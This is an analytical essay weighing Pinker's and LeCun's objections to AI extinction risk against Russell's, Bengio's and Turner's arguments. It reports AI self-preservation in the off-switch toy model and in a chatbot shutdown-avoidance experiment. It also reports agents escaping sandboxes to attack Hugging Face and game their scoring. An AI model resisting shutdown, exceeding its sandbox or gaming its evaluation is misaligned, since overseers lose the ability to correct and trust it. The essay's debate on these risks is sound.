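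The risks from AI and killer gerbils differ even if the harm is finite. With roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected toll is less than a hundredth of one death if the chance of extinction by killer gerbils is one in a trillion, but 80 million deaths if the chance of extinction by AI is 1%. Pinker's objection is fair to the philosophers who argue from astronomical numbers of future people, but Russell had not used that argument.

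The size of *p* is disputed. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half, he says, put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Researchers may be poor forecasters, but their answers are hard to reconcile with Pinker's "infinitesimal".

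Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his later complaint that such worries rest on long chains of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". Each uncertain step does make the conclusion less likely, but ten independent steps at 80% each still leave a chance of about 11%, which is far too high to ignore.

Pinker's point about limited attention still holds. He told Russell that people were "misallocating our worry budget" on AI when climate change, pandemics and nuclear war were known dangers. In the 1970s, he said, people worried about running out of petroleum, but the problem turned out to be too much of it. He also blamed exaggerated fear for keeping other countries from using nuclear power as France had. Russell replied that he was not asking anyone to stop working on climate change. But a talented person who spends a career on AI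 takeover does not spend it on vaccines. How much effort the problem deserves again depends on *p*.

Pinker had also argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that talk of doom makes people give up. He cited a survey in four English-speaking countries, which found that most people who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on themselves and those they love. Émile Torres, a philosopher then writing as Phil, called the phrase "drumbeat of doom" misleading in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Torres accepted that pessimism can make people resigned to disaster, but quoted Bostrom as saying that the aim was "to take a sober look at what could go wrong". The survey doesn't show whether warnings made people selfish or whether selfish people already expected the worst.

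Torres later went further in *Salon*, urging readers to search the book for errors that Pinker had "perhaps intentionally concealed". Pinker replied in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, Why Evolution Is True. Accusations of bad faith from either side are not evidence about the risk from AI.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

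None of this addresses another of Pinker's objections, that superintelligence is a muddled idea. He thinks intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at particular problems, and not a substance that a machine could have more and more of. In 2022, Aaronson tried to get around this in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* by imagining a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. With thousands of other sped-up geniuses as well, people would soon have little left to do in science.

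Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein" and recalled Einstein's impractical call for a world government. He also argued that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much, because particle accelerators and clinical trials run at the pace of the physical world. That does limit how fast a machine could transform medicine or physics, though mathematics doesn't have to wait for experiments. But a machine could be hopeless at world peace and still far outperform everyone at most other things, which is all that Aaronson's example required.

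In the same exchange, Pinker doubted that larger language models would avoid the silly blunders of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Alexander, who had bet on the larger models, reminded him of this four years later in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He notes that GPT-4 could do the simple sums that GPT-3 got wrong, and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Without relying on any theory of intelligence, he argues that each generation has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has given a good reason why the improvement should stop just short of human level.

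That letter was part of a quarrel that began in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates reward "zingers and gotchas". He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which a machine turns human bodies into paperclips, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Alexander had accused him of telling people that they fear AI only because they are male. Pinker never put it so crudely, but his 2015 remark about female lines was aimed at the people predicting doom, so Alexander had a point. Alexander then got personal too, calling Pinker's writing on AI "dishonorable" and saying he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage.

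Pinker's fullest recent statement, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), appeared on 23 November. It begins with the ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker mocks Alexander for putting the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, which he says is higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. He favours AI safety, which his subtitle distinguishes from AI doom. Robbins (2026), in the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it.

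Robbins also quotes Pinker's newest quip, that such odds are "moods with decimal points". The quip is fair in that there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability, and a precise figure can hide that. But the lack of a record is an equally good reason not to be confident that the danger is small. Pinker was also making an estimate, though not a numerical one, when he called the risk potentially infinitesimal in 2020.

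## Yann LeCun: the Terminator, the turbojet and the house cat

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction. LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs, strongly disagrees. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling the idea "preposterously ridiculous" at a press event in Paris in June 2023. According to TechSpot, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

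Without the rudeness, both remarks are denials that offer no premise anyone could check. But LeCun usually gives reasons, and over the years he has given four main ones: machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals, they will have an off switch, nobody can make a technology safe before it is invented, and today's systems are not even as clever as a house cat.

### Horns and orangutans

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. They say intelligence by itself doesn't create that urge, "any more than horns do", and that AI never needed a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. They point out that orangutans are clever but live mostly alone, and that the females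 don't seek dominance, although rival males occasionally fight over them. Pinker's alpha-male remark makes a similar point.

This is a proper argument, but it has the same gap as Pinker's. Natural selection can produce a survival instinct, but so can instrumental convergence, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. This would cause trouble only if the system can foresee that somebody may switch it off, has some way to prevent that, and has an objective that doesn't count heavily against doing so.

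Orangutans are also an awkward example. They are endangered largely because people with no particular urge to dominate them cleared their forests for timber and palm oil.

### An argument about coffee

LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Russell and several other researchers joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell had been saying for years that a robot told to fetch the coffee can't fetch it if it's dead. He described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and a button disables that person. He wrote that the robot will press the button, even without hatred or a built-in survival instinct.

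LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. He said cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. Zador objected that disabling people is risky for the robot, because other people will retaliate.

A small calculation shows how these claims fit together. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let *p* be the probability that the person switches it off before it gets the coffee. The builders have written a penalty *c* into the objective for trying to disable the person. The attempt fails with probability *q*, and then the robot gets no coffee. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 − *q* − *c* if it tries to disable them. It therefore tries only when *q* + *c* is less than *p*.

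| Case | *p* | *q* | *c* | Leave the person alone | Disable the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's robot | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | **0.99** | **1** |
| With LeCun's safeguard | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | **0.99** | **−9** |
| With Zador's retaliation | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.99** | **0.95** |

Russell's robot attacks for a 1% improvement in its chances. With a penalty of 10, it never attacks, however likely the person is to switch it off, because *p* cannot be more than 1. A 5% risk of failure would also stop it here. All three men were right about the toy case, so their dispute is about whether builders can cover everything a capable machine might do.

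If the robot has several ways to keep people from the switch, such as locking the door or copying itself to another computer, it will choose the one with the lowest *q* + *c*. The builders must therefore make that sum at least as large as *p* for every option, and they fail if they overlook even one. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he said that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that people are also trying to avoid a machine nobody can switch off.

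The size of the penalty matters too. If the robot expects to deliver a cup every day for years, it loses all those deliveries if it stops operating at the start. With *p* at 0.01 and no risk of failure, a penalty of 10 stops working once the robot expects to deliver more than 1,000 cups, which would take less than three years. LeCun was right that a robot has no further reason to survive once it has delivered its only cup, but few useful machines have only one task.

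LeCun also argued that builders could add new terms to the objective whenever the machine misbehaved. That is sensible, but the robot has the same reason to prevent somebody from changing its objective as from switching it off, since either may stop it from fetching the coffee. He also suggested building a second machine only to stop the first. Given similar computing power, he said, the second would win "because specialized machines always beat general ones". The claim that they always do has not held up well. In November 2026, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* ranked two general-purpose language models above every system built specially to control robots, although the cleverest systems were also the most expensive to run.

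Russell was often as rude as LeCun. He had told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false" and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". The last phrase was an insult without any reasoning, and LeCun took it as being called stupid. When Zador questioned whether disabling the person was really the best plan, Russell asked whether 2+2 was no longer 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Here he did have an argument, that Zador had changed the problem instead of finding a mistake in the solution. Zador's answer was better. He wrote that if the problem is to find two numbers that add up to 4, the killer robot is like choosing 642 and −638, which is correct but unlikely.

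### Who would be that stupid?

LeCun's comparison with brakes relies on engineers noticing what is missing. Russell replied that engineers build machines with the wrong objective all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook, his own employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this "makes my point for me". Facebook had dropped the objective because it was wrong, after using it on a platform that reached billions of people.

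This is Russell's best reply to LeCun, because it gives an example of competent people doing what LeCun said they would never do. But the example also helps LeCun, who called the episode unremarkable. Engineers saw bad side effects and changed the objective, and the software did nothing to stop them. Whether that would work again depends on whether the next system can resist.

Bengio, acting as mediator, thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle "value misalignment", a mismatch between what a machine pursues and what people want. He guessed that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving this, whereas Russell was not willing to take such a risk. If the remaining 0.1% means the death of everyone, the expected toll is about 8 million people, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry.

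LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He thought this would be easier with machines than with people, because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas people need laws and upbringing. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio said that he was not afraid of the research challenge, but that it wasn't too early to start working on it. Bengio has since become much more worried. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports his warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years.

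Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence when the argument broke out, thought both sides were confused. He thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is a machine's best plan, given its surroundings and what people believe about its objective. Suppose a robot can reach ten possible futures and is switched off in only one of them. If someone picks its objective at random, there is a 90% chance that its favourite future will be one of the other nine. Builders don't pick objectives at random, and Turner credited LeCun and Zador with raising this. Zador's figure of 642 came closest to the debate Turner wanted, but Zador was estimating how often the best plan would involve killing people, and the relevant figure is how often it would involve avoiding the off switch by any means.

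Turner has since cautioned that his early work treated reward as if it were the machine's goal. Rewards change a system's behaviour during training, but the system may not end up wanting the reward itself. This weakens Russell's claim that the robot will "necessarily" press the button, because a robot trained to fetch coffee may have learned habits that don't amount to maximising coffee. It weakens LeCun's safeguard just as much, because a penalty of 10 in the training score doesn't guarantee a robot that is averse to hurting people, especially if it never had a chance to hurt anyone during training.

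### The off switch

In Paris in 2023, LeCun said that AI would still run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that if people realise it isn't safe, "you just don't build it". His argument assumes that people will recognise the danger in time and still be able to act. Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the switch and taken steps to protect it. He writes that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by just putting stones on the right squares.

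The comparison suits a machine that plans better than people do in the real world, and LeCun told the same audience that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. Russell also says that Alan Turing raised the idea of turning off the power "at strategic moments" without putting much faith in it. But the passage he quotes is weak support, because Turing wrote that people should feel greatly humbled even if this worked, and he gave no reason there why it would fail.

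The evidence about today's machines is mixed. Hinton has described an experiment in which a chatbot tried to avoid being shut down, and concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered, and had explained how it might copy itself to another server. These details make the result less striking. In terms of the coffee example, the researchers had set *c* to zero and pointed to the button. The experiment shows that a language model can follow Russell's logic when somebody removes the safeguards, but not how often one would do so under ordinary instructions.

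### The turbojet and the house cat

LeCun's father was an aeronautical engineer, which may be why he compares AI safety with jet engines. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reports him saying that discussing AI safety now is like asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which did not exist yet. Turbojets later became extremely reliable. However, Frank Whittle applied for his turbojet patent in January 1930, so there was already a design whose safety people could have discussed that year.

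*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes a longer version, in which LeCun moves the date to 1920 and says that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement". He says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". The comparison can't support that last claim, because no jet engine, however badly designed, could have wiped out humanity. The lead-time reply to Ng applies here too.

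In Paris, LeCun also conceded that people who called current language models unsafe were right, but he said such models were "not the future". He predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years, and his reassurance about safety depended on that forecast. So far it has been wrong, as language models are still at the centre of the field more than three years later.

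LeCun used the house cat to make a similar argument. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that they would first need at least "a hint of a design" for a machine that could outsmart a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he explained that a cat has a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, and that the leading AI systems had none of these. In slides for a Harvard talk that March, LeCun (2024) also noted that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in one go.

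The house cat joke is LeCun's most testable, since he named the abilities that would prove him wrong. It is out of date on reasoning, memory and planning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model plays unfamiliar games by working out how they behave and keeping notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. These notes serve as memory within the game, though a sceptic could say they are not the kind of memory a cat has.

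The physical world is harder for language models. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put them in charge of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Progress in robot control has been fast. Playground tracks five benchmarks and counts a task as reliably done if a system succeeds at least four times in five. In August 2026 the best system could reliably do a quarter of the tasks. By November the figure was 43%, and language models, which LeCun described as merely predicting the next word, led the overall ranking. But Playground also found that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. A cat can jump onto a shelf unaided, but Anthropic found that language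 models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, and do much better when they supervise a controller that is already trained.

Cats are still better than machines at physical skills such as jumping. But this matters much less for AI existential risk than LeCun's joke implies, because a machine could do enormous damage through computer networks without those skills.

### The leaky sandbox

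In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents. He replied that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and he said the incidents were "totally preventable".

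He also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded" and later "crazy", and accused safety researchers of paranoia. None of this is a reason to think Amodei is wrong about AI. LeCun's complaint that talk of extinction frightens the public is more serious. He had told Axios in May that such talk was making some high school students depressed (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). Like Jordan's, this complaint concerns the effects of the warnings, not whether they are true.

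The explanation about sandboxes is a real argument, and we can check it against an outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR also found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

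LeCun is right that better isolation could have prevented the break-in, and METR's findings can be explained without hatred or an evolved urge to dominate. The agents don't fit the simplest version of Russell's story either, in which a machine pursues only its own task of fetching coffee. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group.

But the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" only if OpenAI asked for a passing score by any means. It had asked them to solve the tasks, and they pursued the score by a route that nobody had managed to block. Russell had warned about this kind of behavior in 2019, though this case was far short of catastrophe. LeCun replied then that only the unbelievably stupid would leave out the safeguards. In 2023 he was still confident that people were "not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they had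 not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. If he is right that one of the world's leading AI companies built its sandboxes horribly, people worried about AI have one more reason not to rely on safeguards.
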